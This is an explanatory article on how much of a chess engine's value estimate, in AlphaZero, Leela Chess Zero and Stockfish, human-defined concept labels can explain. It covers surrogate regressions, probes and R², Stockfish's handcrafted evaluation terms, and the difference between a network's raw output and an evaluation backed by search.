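# How much of a superhuman chess engine's evaluation human concepts explain

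## A chess network's value estimate and the concepts used to explain it

Chess engines built around a neural network, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, rate a position with a single number between −1 (loss) and +1 (win). This number, the network's value estimate, predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. The network learned to calculate it by training on games the engine played against itself, without anyone writing down a rule for it. With the network's help, the engine plays better than any human.

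Chess players also evaluate positions, but they use concepts such as material (who has more pieces, and which ones), mobility, king safety, and space. Programmers long ago wrote formulas for many of these concepts, so a computer can calculate, for example, a mobility score for any position. Here, a concept label is a number computed by a rule that people wrote. The question is how much of the network's value estimate these labels account for, meaning how closely the estimate can be predicted from a position's labels alone, without the board.

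A percentage for how much of a chess network's evaluation human concepts explain means very little unless the reader knows how it was measured. It depends on which value is being explained (the network's raw output, or a score that also draws on a search through future moves), which labels are available, which positions are sampled, and what kind of model combines the labels into a prediction. Changing any of these can change the percentage a lot, even if the network stays the same.

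### What AlphaZero's value estimate predicts

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero's network as a function that takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, a probability for each possible move, and $v$ is the value estimate. The input consists of 8×8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, in the current position and the seven before it, plus the player's colour, castling rights and counters for the draw rules. It includes no mobility score or measure of king safety, so if the network has anything like those concepts, it developed them in training.

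For training, AlphaZero plays itself. At the end of a game the rules give a result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term pulls $v$ towards the result of the game. The middle term pulls the policy towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the move probabilities that AlphaZero's search produced, and the last term keeps the weights small. The guess that minimises squared error is the average result. If ten games pass through positions that the network cannot tell apart, and the player to move wins three, draws six and loses one, the best guess is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. So $v$ approximates the expected result from the position, $\mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$.

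AlphaZero's value estimate is a forecast of how its own games end. The 2017 chess run consisted of 44 million such games, with some deliberate randomness in the choice of moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) set up a later training run to study the network's concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, and in that run the engine also resigned most hopeless games instead of playing them out. Under perfect play, the value of a position could only be −1, 0 or +1. But an estimate of 0.2 in a theoretically drawn position need not be a mistake, because the defender may sometimes go wrong.

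During a game, AlphaZero chooses moves using a Monte Carlo tree search rather than $v$ alone. The search runs a series of simulations that each start from the current position and follow a line of moves. At every step it favours moves that the policy rates highly, that it has rarely tried, and that have led to good values so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it. The search then adds one visit to each move on the path and includes the new value in that move's mean, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains for AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor. Say a move has four visits and a mean of 0.10, and a fifth simulation returns 0.30 (from the perspective of the player who makes the move). The new mean is (4 × 0.10 + 0.30)/5 = 0.14. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

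Older engines use minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best reply and uses the score of one final position as the score of the starting position. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large tree, whereas minimax carries the largest errors back to the starting position.

AlphaZero can thus give one position two quite different evaluations. The network's output $v$ is a static evaluation, computed in a single pass without trying out any moves. The mean after a search is a search-backed evaluation. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero, using search, beat the 2016 computer champion with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games. McGrath and colleagues likewise call AlphaZero superhuman when the network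 is paired with its search, but they study the network without it, so the evaluation they examine comes from only one component of the superhuman player.

### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues wrote in the journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that sharing the code or the weights was technically infeasible. Outsiders can instead examine the network of Leela Chess Zero, which *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) introduces as AlphaZero's open-source counterpart. Like AlphaZero, Leela learned to evaluate positions through self-play, with no knowledge beyond the rules.

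AlphaZero outputs a single expected score, while Leela's networks have given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). On the scale from −1 to +1, their value estimate is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, so it doesn't show how likely a draw is. A quiet position with 30% wins, 60% draws and 10% losses has a value of 0.2, and so does a wild one with 60% wins and 40% losses, though a player would be unlikely to describe them in the same words.

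The architecture has changed as well. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small groups of neighbouring squares. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes the Leela team's Chessformer as a transformer with up to 240 million parameters. Researchers who report a result about "Leela's evaluation" therefore have to say which network they tested.

### Stockfish's two evaluations

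Most of the concept labels in this research come from a third engine, Stockfish, which is free, open source and has a different ancestry. From its first release in 2008 until version 12 in 2020, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts, Stockfish scored positions with a handcrafted evaluation. In the notation of Silver and colleagues it is a weighted sum,

$$v(s, w) = \phi(s)^{\top} w,$$

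where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features that programmers defined and $w$ holds the weights they tuned, partly by hand and partly automatically. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, group the features of a late version into thirteen terms, from material to threats, which the engine simply adds up.

Stockfish's sum is reliable only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, the material count is off by a queen. Stockfish therefore runs a short extra search to resolve pending captures and checks before it applies the formula. AlphaZero's network evaluates a position without this extra search, so the two static evaluations serve somewhat different purposes.

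The replacement, NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), came from shogi, or Japanese chess. It is a small network that works from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces. A typical move changes only part of its computation, so it runs fast on an ordinary processor. Its developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions produced by a search of moderate depth, so that its score, computed without search, would imitate one backed by search. DeepMind, by contrast, trained AlphaZero on game results. NNUE entered Stockfish's code on 6 August 2020. In one of the first tests, listed in Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* post, it played 60,000 games against the handcrafted evaluation, winning 24,193 and losing 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo rating points. NNUE became the default in Stockfish 12, which kept the old function as an option.

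By the time Stockfish removed its handcrafted evaluation, NNUE's lead over it had grown to about 250 Elo points, according to the project's *Syzygy tablebases* documentation page. With that lead, the side using NNUE would score roughly 81 points out of 100. The page dates the removal to August 2023, which looks slightly late, because Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) lists a commit from 13 July that tidies up after the removal. The first official release without the old code was version 16.1, in February 2024, and Stockfish's announcement calls it the move to a fully neural evaluation.

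The developers removed the classical evaluation mostly for reasons of code maintenance. In the commit message, reproduced on Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* page, they call the function "probably the best of its class". But they had left it unchanged since version 12, it made up about a quarter of the code, and Stockfish by then used it only for positions that a material advantage had nearly decided. Removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by roughly 2 Elo.

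The 250 points do not measure how far human concepts fall short. The handcrafted evaluation combines its terms in one fixed way, and a different combination of the same terms might do better. Playing strength also does not convert into a share of variance. Small differences between similar positions can decide games between strong engines, and a formula may track the broad swings in value very well while getting those differences wrong.

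For research on concepts, an old Stockfish has another advantage over a current one: its handcrafted terms predate the use of Leela's scores to train Stockfish. The developers of Stockfish 19 trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network, so using its score to explain Leela's value would be partly circular.

### Labels to value, and activations to label

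The literature on human concepts in AlphaZero includes regressions in both directions between a network and a set of labels.

A surrogate model predicts the network's value estimate from the concept labels. McGrath and colleagues used the form

$$\hat v(s) = \tanh\left(w_1 c_1(s) + \dots + w_N c_N(s) + b\right),$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the labels, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from the fit, and tanh is the S-shaped function that keeps the output between −1 and +1, as it does in AlphaZero's own final step. The surrogate never sees the board or the inside of the network. Whatever it gets right, it gets right from the labels.

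A probe predicts one concept label from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations after each of its twenty main blocks, and McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for every concept at every block. A good fit means a simple formula can predict the concept from that block's activations.

Only the surrogate model measures how much of the value the labels explain. A probe can succeed on a concept that hardly affects the value. For instance, the player's colour is part of AlphaZero's input, so a probe could recover it perfectly, yet colour alone is little help in predicting who is winning. McGrath and colleagues note that their probes do not determine how concepts relate to the network's outputs, and they ran the surrogate regression for that reason. Adding up probe scores would not work either, because fifty concepts that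 a probe recovers with 90% accuracy may together account for most of the value or for a small part of it.

The surrogate also can't show whether the network computes anything resembling the labels. It could predict $v$ very well even if the network didn't, as long as what the network does compute correlates with them. "Explained" is used here in its statistical sense, meaning that the labels carry enough information to reproduce $v$.

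### Explained variance on five positions

The usual score for a surrogate model is explained variance, written R². For positions $i = 1, \dots, n$ with values $v_i$, predictions $\hat v_i$ and average value $\bar v$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

The difference $v_i - \hat v_i$ is the residual, the part of the value that the model misses. McGrath and colleagues use "residual" for the square of this difference. A model with no errors has an R² of 1. A model that always predicts the average, whatever the labels, has an R² of 0, and one that does worse than that on new positions has a negative R².

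Take five invented positions and a crude surrogate that knows only the material balance, counted in pawns, and multiplies it by 0.2.

| Position | Material balance | Prediction | Network's value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | +1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | −1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| E | −3 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.39. The average value is 0.1, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.36 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 1.10. So R² = 1 − 0.39/1.10, or about 0.65, which means material explains about 65% of the variance.

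Nearly all of the error comes from position D, where the network prefers the player to move even though that player is a pawn down. Suppose the pawn was sacrificed for an attack on the king. Without D, the same formula reaches an R² of 0.97 on the other four positions. If D is kept and an added label for king attacks raises its prediction by 0.6, R² is again 0.97. If instead a search refutes the attack and revises D's value to −0.3, with the other four values unchanged, material alone reaches an R² of 0.96.

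Fitting can also raise R² without adding any information. An ordinary least-squares line through the five original points raises it from 0.65 to 0.69. A model with five adjustable weights and five sufficiently varied labels could match every value exactly, giving an R² of 1, whatever the labels meant. The score should therefore come from positions left out of the fit. McGrath and colleagues set aside 30,000 positions to test their probes.

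## Choosing the human-labelled concepts

A surrogate model can only use the information in its labels, so the choice of labels limits how high its R² can be. Stockfish, the usual source of labels, can print the score of each term in its handcrafted evaluation for almost any position.

The terms in that printout are more complicated than their names. "Material" depends on where the pieces stand, "king safety" includes a measure of mobility, and the code calculates "winnable" from the sum of the other terms.

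### The terms and how Stockfish combines them

The table follows the source code of Stockfish 12, in the copy that Debian distributes.

| Term | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Material | The value of each piece, adjusted for the square it stands on |
| Imbalance | Bonuses and penalties for combinations of pieces, such as two bishops |
| Pawns | Pawn structure, including isolated, doubled and connected pawns |
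| Knights | Outposts (advanced squares that no enemy pawn can attack) and distance from their own king |
| Bishops | The same, plus a penalty for own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour |
| Rooks | Open files, and a penalty for a rook that its own king hems in |
| Queens | A penalty if an enemy rook or bishop threatens a pin or a discovered attack |
| Mobility | The number of useful squares each piece attacks |
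| King safety | The pawns around the king, enemy attacks near it and the checks available to the enemy |
| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces, especially poorly protected ones |
| Passed pawns | How far each has advanced, and whether its path is clear |
| Space | Safe squares on the four central files, on a side's own half of the board |
| Winnable | A correction for how hard an advantage will be to convert |

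Stockfish scores most terms separately for White and Black and subtracts Black's score from White's. Each score consists of two numbers, one for the middlegame (mg) and one for the endgame (eg), because the same feature can matter more at one stage than at the other. To get a single number, the engine blends them:

$$\text{label} = p\,(mg_W - mg_B) + (1-p)\,(eg_W - eg_B)$$

The weight $p$ is the game phase. In a 2022 copy of Stockfish's material code, it depends only on the non-pawn pieces. It is 1 when nearly all of them are on the board and falls linearly to 0 as they come off.

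We can try it on a position where White has a king on g1, rooks on d1 and f1, a bishop on c3 and pawns on a2, b2, c2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, rooks on a8 and f8, a bishop on c6 and pawns on a7, b7, c7, f7, g7 and h7. The two sides mirror each other, except that White has a rook on the open d-file while Black's matching rook is still on a8.

For mobility, Stockfish counts the squares each piece attacks, but ignores any that an enemy pawn covers and a few that the piece's own side occupies. The rook on d1 has eleven such squares, which a lookup table turns into a score of 48 for the middlegame and 164 for the endgame. The rook on a8 has five, for scores of 11 and 99. The other pieces cancel out, so White leads by 37 in the middlegame score and by 65 in the endgame score. With two rooks and a bishop on each side, the phase is 0.25, and the mobility label comes to

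$$0.25 \times 37 + 0.75 \times 65 = 58,$$

or a little over a quarter of a pawn in the engine's units. That is from White's point of view. AlphaZero's value estimate is from the point of view of the player to move, so with Black to move the label has to be −58.

The open file also gives White 48 and 27 points under "rooks". The same file therefore raises two labels, which makes it harder to tell later which one explains the engine's evaluation. "Space" is zero for both sides because the code turns that term off once the queens are gone.

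### Formulas inside the labels

Imbalance is a second-degree polynomial in the piece counts. If $n_i$ is White's number of pieces of type $i$ and $m_j$ is Black's number of type $j$, White's share is

$$I_W = \sum_i n_i\Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,n_j + \sum_{j<i} b_{ij}\,m_j\Big),$$

where the $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are fixed coefficients. The label is $(I_W - I_B)/16$. Tord Romstad, who devised the polynomial, starts his explanation in TalkChess' *Stockfish* thread from the idea that a material evaluation is a function of ten variables, namely the piece counts. The code adds the bishop pair as if it were another type of piece. By itself the pair is worth about 89 points in the middlegame. Each pawn on the same side adds about 6 to that, and a queen takes off about 13. So the value of one concept depends on others, which is what "interaction" means, and it happens inside a single label.

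King safety is even less like a simple count. The code first adds up a danger score $d$ for each king. For example, a safe check by an enemy rook adds 1,084, and the absence of an enemy queen subtracts 873. The sum also includes the difference between the two sides' mobility scores, so mobility affects the evaluation twice. If $d$ is above 100, the code subtracts $d^2/4096$ from the middlegame score and $d/16$ from the endgame score.

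Because $d$ is squared, each danger adds more to the penalty when others are present. A safe rook check adds 287 middlegame points if there is no other danger, but 816 if $d$ is already 1,000. If $d$ is 1,000 with the enemy queen on the board, removing the queen would subtract 873 from $d$ and cut the penalty from 244 to 4, all else equal.

A surrogate that is linear in these labels is therefore not linear in the facts on the board, because the labels already contain some interactions that Stockfish's programmers worked out over the years. A later test for interactions between labels will not detect these. Someone who starts from piece counts and attacked squares would need a more flexible model to reach the same R².

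### Why "winnable" is circular

Stockfish calculates winnable last, after it has added up the other twelve terms. Call their middlegame and endgame sums $M$ and $E$. The code adjusts both for features such as the number of pawns and the placement of the kings, and then multiplies the endgame sum by a scale factor $\sigma$, which is low when the material makes a draw likely:

$$M' = M + u, \qquad E' = \sigma\,(E + w)$$

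Here $u$ and $w$ are the adjustments, which the code caps so that they can't turn an advantage for one side into an advantage for the other. In the printout, winnable is $M' - M$ for the middlegame and $E' - E$ for the endgame. Because this is the difference between the total and the sum of the first twelve terms, the thirteen numbers add up to the total.

In the position above, the endgame adjustment takes 8 points off the leader's score. The bishops are on opposite colours, which is known to make a draw more likely, so $\sigma$ is 52/64. If the other terms gave White an endgame lead of 100, the adjustment would reduce it to 92 and scaling by $\sigma$ would reduce it to about 75, making winnable about −25. With a lead of 200, the total would be 156 and winnable −44. The pawns, kings and bishops are the same in both cases, so winnable changes only because the score from the other terms does.

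Besides measuring how drawish a position is, this label gives a surrogate a good part of the evaluation it is supposed to predict. A winnable score of −44, for example, shows that White is ahead and roughly by how much. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson ranked winnable second only to material in importance for Stockfish's neural network, NNUE. Some of that importance must come from the terms that winnable reuses.

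Dropping the label is also a problem, because no other term in the list accounts for opposite-coloured bishops. A cleaner solution is to replace winnable with its ingredients, such as a yes/no label for opposite-coloured bishops, the number of pawns, and whether there are pawns on both wings. None of these depends on who is ahead. The surrogate would then need to multiply them by the other labels, which a linear model can't do, but the effect would at least show up as an interaction rather than a concept.

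### Facts and prices

McGrath and colleagues point out that some labels only state whether a feature is present, while others also include a judgement of its value. For example, one label states only whether an open file has rooks or queens of both colours on it. The threats term covers what is under attack and also assigns a value to each attack. In Stockfish 12, a safe pawn attacking a piece is worth 173 points in the middlegame, and a knight attacking a rook is worth 89.

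McGrath and colleagues note that a probe's low accuracy on threats could mean that the network doesn't compute the attacks or that it weights them differently from the label. Surrogate models have the same problem. Imagine a large set of middlegame positions that are equal apart from White's threats. White has no threats in a third of them, a pawn attacks a piece in another third, and a knight attacks a rook in the rest. Suppose the network adds 0.05 to its value for the pawn's threat and 0.10 for the knight's. A straight line fitted to predict the value from the combined threats score then has an R² of only about 0.26. With a separate yes/no label for each kind of threat instead, R² is 1.

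In this example, the network and Stockfish evaluate the same facts and differ only in the values they assign to them. A linear surrogate can scale the threats label as a whole, but it can't change the value of one threat relative to another. So a low R² with Stockfish's terms does not show that the network uses something humans have no name for. Splitting the terms into their parts is an easy way to find out how much of the shortfall comes from differences in assigned values.

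### Other sources of labels

Plain piece counts depend the least on human judgement. The usual version consists of five numbers, the differences between the two sides in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and the regression estimates what each piece is worth. Piece counts also capture the least about a position, since two positions with the same pieces get the same prediction wherever those pieces stand.

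McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 labels of their own, mostly for more specific facts such as forks, pins, connected rooks, isolated pawns and the number of attacked squares around the king. Many labels come in separate versions for the player, the opponent and the difference between them, so they cover far fewer than 116 distinct ideas. The 93 labels they took from Stockfish 8 are likewise variants of thirteen scores, split by side and game phase, and one of those thirteen is the total.

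Some of the custom labels stretch the idea of a concept. The label for a mate threat is true if the opponent could give checkmate at once, were it their turn, so computing it requires looking one move ahead. Another group of labels records whether a capture on a certain square happened on the next move of the actual game. The board does not determine that, even though McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function of the network's input. Such a label may be a reasonable target for a probe, but in a surrogate it would leak information about the future into the prediction. McGrath and colleagues also describe a doubled pawn as a file with "one or more" pawns of one colour, which would apply to every pawn on the board, so the code presumably checks for two or more.

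Pálsson and Björnsson used a shorter list of concepts, including differences in piece counts and yes/no facts such as whether a side has the bishop pair or controls an open file. They left material and imbalance out of this regression because those terms partly overlap with concepts already on the list.

Researchers can use human commentary to include ideas that nobody can define precisely. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) searches move-by-move comments on 10,000 Go games for terms players use, such as "shape" or "sente" (roughly, the initiative). These terms are not concept labels in the sense used here, because no rule computes them from the board. A comment also reflects only what the annotator found worth mentioning. If a chess comment doesn't mention king safety, both kings may be safe, or the annotator may have been focused on something else.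 And a new position has no label until somebody writes about it.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had eight language models propose yes/no concepts as short Python functions. The researchers tested each concept on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rated as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that it rated as clearly worse. They kept a concept only if it was true more often in the better positions, by over one percentage point. "Ahead in material", for instance, was true in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. They also rejected a concept if an existing one was already true in more than 70% of the better positions where the new one was true, unless the new one separated better positions from worse ones more sharply.

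The result was 192 functions, some of which no chess teacher would recognise. One requires a two-point lead in material inside the rectangle from c3 to f6. Anyone can check this rule, but it is hardly a human concept in the way a passed pawn is. If such rules count, the share of the value that "human concepts" explain can grow just because a program writes more of them.

### Stockfish 8 or Stockfish 14.1

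McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8, from 2016, because AlphaZero had beaten that version and a book by the chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already described how the two differ. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) also uses Stockfish 8 to score 200,000 positions from the website Lichess, then uses those scores to find the matching concepts inside a Leela network and guide written commentary. Pálsson and Björnsson instead used version 14.1, which let them compare the handcrafted evaluation and NNUE within one engine.

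Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 14.1 provide different labels. Only the list for 14.1 includes winnable. Both lists include king safety, but its formula changed. King danger affected only the middlegame score until May 2017, when the developers added a fraction of it to the endgame score, according to a commit message from that month in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170518-0119*. With a danger score of 1,000 and a phase of 0.25, the Stockfish 12 formula gives a penalty of 108, while a formula with only the middlegame part would give 61.

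Pálsson and Björnsson found that king safety explained little of NNUE's evaluation, but they tested one definition of king safety, and a study with Stockfish 8 tests another. McGrath and colleagues call the choice of engine and version arbitrary, and add that no grandmaster's judgement is the same as Stockfish's.

Current versions of Stockfish can't produce these labels at all, so researchers who want them need version 16 or older.

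### A checklist for label sets

- Coverage: does the set include the things strong players talk about? For their regression on AlphaZero's value, McGrath and colleagues used six Stockfish terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Passed pawns were not among them. In Stockfish 12 a pawn one step from promotion, with nothing in its way, can be worth more than 800 points, so in many endgames that model lacked the main fact about the position.

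- Independence from the total score: could someone work out a label without first evaluating the position? The total itself fails this test, and winnable fails it in part. Labels chosen because they separate good positions from bad ones, like those of Press and Golubev, need a fresh set of positions for the final measurement. The labels should also be reasonably independent of each other, and the Chess Programming Wiki warns engine programmers that hidden dependencies among features are easy to miss.

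- Computability: does the rule return a meaningful number for every position in the sample? Stockfish 12 prints no terms when a king is in check. If one side is far ahead, the code stops early to save time, and the terms it has skipped appear as zero even when the board is full of threats. In some endgames with very few pieces it uses a special formula and skips the terms altogether. Unless researchers filter out such cases, the surrogate will treat these zeros as facts about chess.

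- Omissions: what can affect the network's value but not the labels? AlphaZero receives the previous seven positions and a counter for the fifty-move rule. Stockfish 12 also uses that counter, shrinking its score as the count rises, but only after it has added up the terms, so no label contains it. Plans that take many moves are mostly missing too. And each of these sets leaves out any idea that neither a person nor a program has yet put into words.

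## Explaining the network's own output or an evaluation backed by search

A concept label describes the current board. The evaluation it should explain may be based on that board alone or on thousands of boards that could arise from it. McGrath and colleagues fitted their labels to the network's raw output, before any search. If they had used the value after a search, a deep Stockfish score or the result of the game, the R² would have measured how well the concepts explained that instead.

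### Four possible targets

| Target | What R² measures | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | How much of the network's output without search the labels reproduce | Run Leela for one node |
| Value after *N* nodes | How much of the evaluation behind the engine's moves they reproduce | Run Leela for *N* nodes |
| Deep Stockfish score | How well they predict the verdict of a different engine after long calculation | Run Stockfish to a stated depth, node count or time |
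| Game result | How well they forecast who wins | Read it from the game record |

The command "go nodes 1" makes Leela stop searching after one evaluation and output the network's raw value. In Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), the project's testers used this command to get the network's value after every legal move in a set of puzzles.

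A larger number gives a searched value. In a search that averages, as AlphaZero's does, the value of the starting position after $N$ evaluations is roughly

$$Q_N = \frac{v_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_{N-1}}{N},$$

where $v_0$ is the raw value and the $u_i$ are the network's values for later positions, from the viewpoint of the player to move at the start. With $N = 1$ this is the raw value. With $N = 800$ the raw value has a weight of 1/800, and nearly everything else comes from the same network applied to other boards. "Leela's evaluation after search" is therefore a whole family of targets, and a study has to give $N$.

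Stockfish's score also needs careful interpretation because it changes with search depth. *Matilda* (2026), a model that combines engine search with predictions of human moves, compares Stockfish's analyses of the same positions at depths 14 and 21. The two move rankings had a correlation of 0.869, but the top move matched in only 67.8% of cases.

The game result is the noisiest target. If a position leads to three wins, six draws and one loss, scored as 1, 0 and −1, the results have a variance of 0.36. No set of labels can explain this variance, because the position doesn't determine the result. The amount of variance depends on who is playing. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks of similar design on two kinds of games. The network trained on Leela's games against itself predicted the correct outcome (win, draw or loss) in 89.0% of test positions,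 compared with 62.8% for the one trained on human blitz games. A low R² on human results may therefore be due more to the unpredictability of blitz than to the labels.

### A hanging queen

White has a king on g1, a queen on d2, a rook on f1 and pawns on a2, b2, c3, f4, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on e5, a rook on f8 and pawns on a7, b7, c6, f7, g7 and h7. Material is level, but it is White's move and the pawn on f4 can capture the undefended queen, so any search will return a value close to +1.

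The static terms barely reflect this. Material and imbalance are about zero because both sides have the same pieces. The threats term includes the attack on the queen, but in Stockfish 12 a safe pawn attacking a piece earns at most 173 points, plus a few smaller bonuses if the piece is loose. The same code values a queen at more than 2,500 points.

Raising the weight on threats doesn't solve the problem. If it is Black's turn in the same position, Black moves the queen away and the game is roughly level. Stockfish's terms do not depend on whose turn it is, so every label changes sign when measured from the viewpoint of the player to move. A linear surrogate with a constant near zero must therefore predict some number $x$ when White is to move and $-x$ when Black is, while the searched values are about 1 and 0. The squared error is smallest at $x = 0.5$, which leaves the model wrong by 0.5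 both times. A model that could weigh a player's own threats differently from the opponent's would do better.

Such positions are hard to explain with static labels in general because a searched value is an average over later boards. Even if the labels explain the network's value well on each of those boards, the starting position's labels explain $Q_N$ only to the extent that they are still about the same at the end of the important lines. A quiet move changes mobility a little and material not at all, but after a run of captures the relevant labels belong to a position the surrogate never received.

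The developers of NNUE left such positions out of the training data. In late 2020, Gary Linscott reported in *Pytorch NNUE training* that skipping positions where the recorded best move was a capture seemed to work quite well. Two years later, Xu (2022) reported in *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614* that the project had searched its earlier training data to depth 6 and discarded positions where either of the two best moves was a capture. This removed about half of the data that went through the filter. Stockfish can do without these positions in training because it plays out pending captures before it calls the static function. A study that explains searched values on all positions includes the cases these programmers removed.

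The raw value should also be close to +1 here, unlike the labels, because AlphaZero's input includes whose turn it is, and in its training games a player who could take a free queen would nearly always have taken it and won. McGrath and colleagues have some evidence for this. They predicted Stockfish 8's static total from AlphaZero's activations and looked at the positions with the largest errors. In all twelve where the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's total, White could capture Black's queen. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that they tried, so they had not searched for a good example.

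For a one-move capture, the raw and searched values probably agree with each other but not with the labels. The two values should differ when a combination runs deeper than the network can look ahead in a single pass.

### When the search is wrong

A deep search is not always the better target for explanation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. The paper's network gave the defender a 2.2% chance of winning, 76.3% of drawing and 21.5% of losing, for a value of about −0.19. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and scored the position at +7 for its own side. The paper equates a score of +3 with a winning chance of over 99%, and Stockfish's score stayed above that for more than a hundred moves, but the game was drawn.

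In another game, Leela trapped a rook, and Stockfish's score turned negative only several moves later, even though its searches covered hundreds of millions of positions. These two games were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. But a surrogate that correctly predicted a draw in the fortress would get a lower R² against the Stockfish target.

### How search gets into a static evaluation

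Every network discussed here produces a static evaluation, even though the engine learned it with the help of search.

AlphaZero chose each move in its training games after 800 simulations, according to McGrath and colleagues. The raw value therefore forecasts how the game will end if both players search, not how it would end if the network played on without search. In 80% of the games, AlphaZero resigned once the value gave it an expected score of 5% or less. When a game ended this way, the result used to train the network was partly the engine's own evaluation.

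Leela's value has the same kind of target. Leela-CF, as Monroe and colleagues call a recent Leela network, learned from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself at 600 nodes per move. Their paper describes this as distilling a model with search into another model.

NNUE at first learned to imitate Stockfish's own searches. In *Dev Builds » 20211126-1716*, VandeVondele (2021) lists a later mixture of Leela and Stockfish data, with a new option to filter out positions whose evaluation fits badly with the game's result. Xu's December 2022 update added about 9.5 billion positions from Leela's training data. For version 18, the Stockfish project reports using more than 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data. The Stockfish 19 announcement does not specify whether the Leela network used search when it rescored the training positions.

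The most direct case is a transformer trained at Google DeepMind and described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 search each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. They converted the resulting 15.3 billion scores to winning percentages and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict them from the position and the move alone. The network does not search when it plays, but explaining its output means explaining an approximation to a short Stockfish search.

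Ruoss and colleagues write that Stockfish 16's network learned from an earlier Stockfish that used human heuristics. That fits the first NNUE networks, but the updates from 2021 and 2022 show that the networks were being trained partly on Leela's data well before version 16 came out in 2023. The transformer's values therefore derive from Stockfish's search and NNUE, and through them from games that Leela played with search.

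The labels also depend on search. According to Stockfish's introduction of NNUE, the programmers of the handcrafted evaluation tested and tuned its terms on their testing platform, Fishtest, by having versions of the engine play each other. The engine searched during those games, so the bonus for a pawn's threat was chosen to work well in an engine that would have found most real captures anyway. This may be one reason the bonus is so small compared with the value of a queen.

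The raw and searched values are still different targets. In training, the network learns what regularities it can from searched games, while a search during evaluation examines the particular position.

### Which system is superhuman

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between engines with and without search. Monroe and colleagues later tested Leela-CF, which has 191 million parameters. Both rating scales set the same 270-million-parameter transformer at 2299, so the ratings can be compared even though they come from separate tournaments.

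| Network | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela-CF (2026) | 2374 | 2466 | not in the test |

"Policy only" means playing the move with the highest probability. "Value only" means evaluating the position after each legal move and picking the best. Monroe and Chalmers point out that this emulates a search one move deep. A single raw value isn't enough to choose a move, so it has no playing strength of its own.

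For T82, 400 simulations add 440 points to the value-only rating. A player with that lead would expect to score about 93%. The advantage of Leela-CF over T82 without search is much smaller, and for the value-only players it is within the margin of error. (Ruoss and colleagues call T82 a convolutional network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which takes the network apart, identifies it as a transformer with the same 15 layers and width of 768, so the earlier description is presumably a mistake.)

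These ratings are not comparable with those of human players, because the scale comes from games that the reference model played against bots on Lichess. The same model reached 2895 in blitz against humans, nearly 600 points higher, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. They offer several explanations for the gap: humans resign lost games that bots would play on, humans and bots rarely play each other, and bots may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. If the last explanation is right, games against humans reveal less of the tactical weakness that comes from playing without search.

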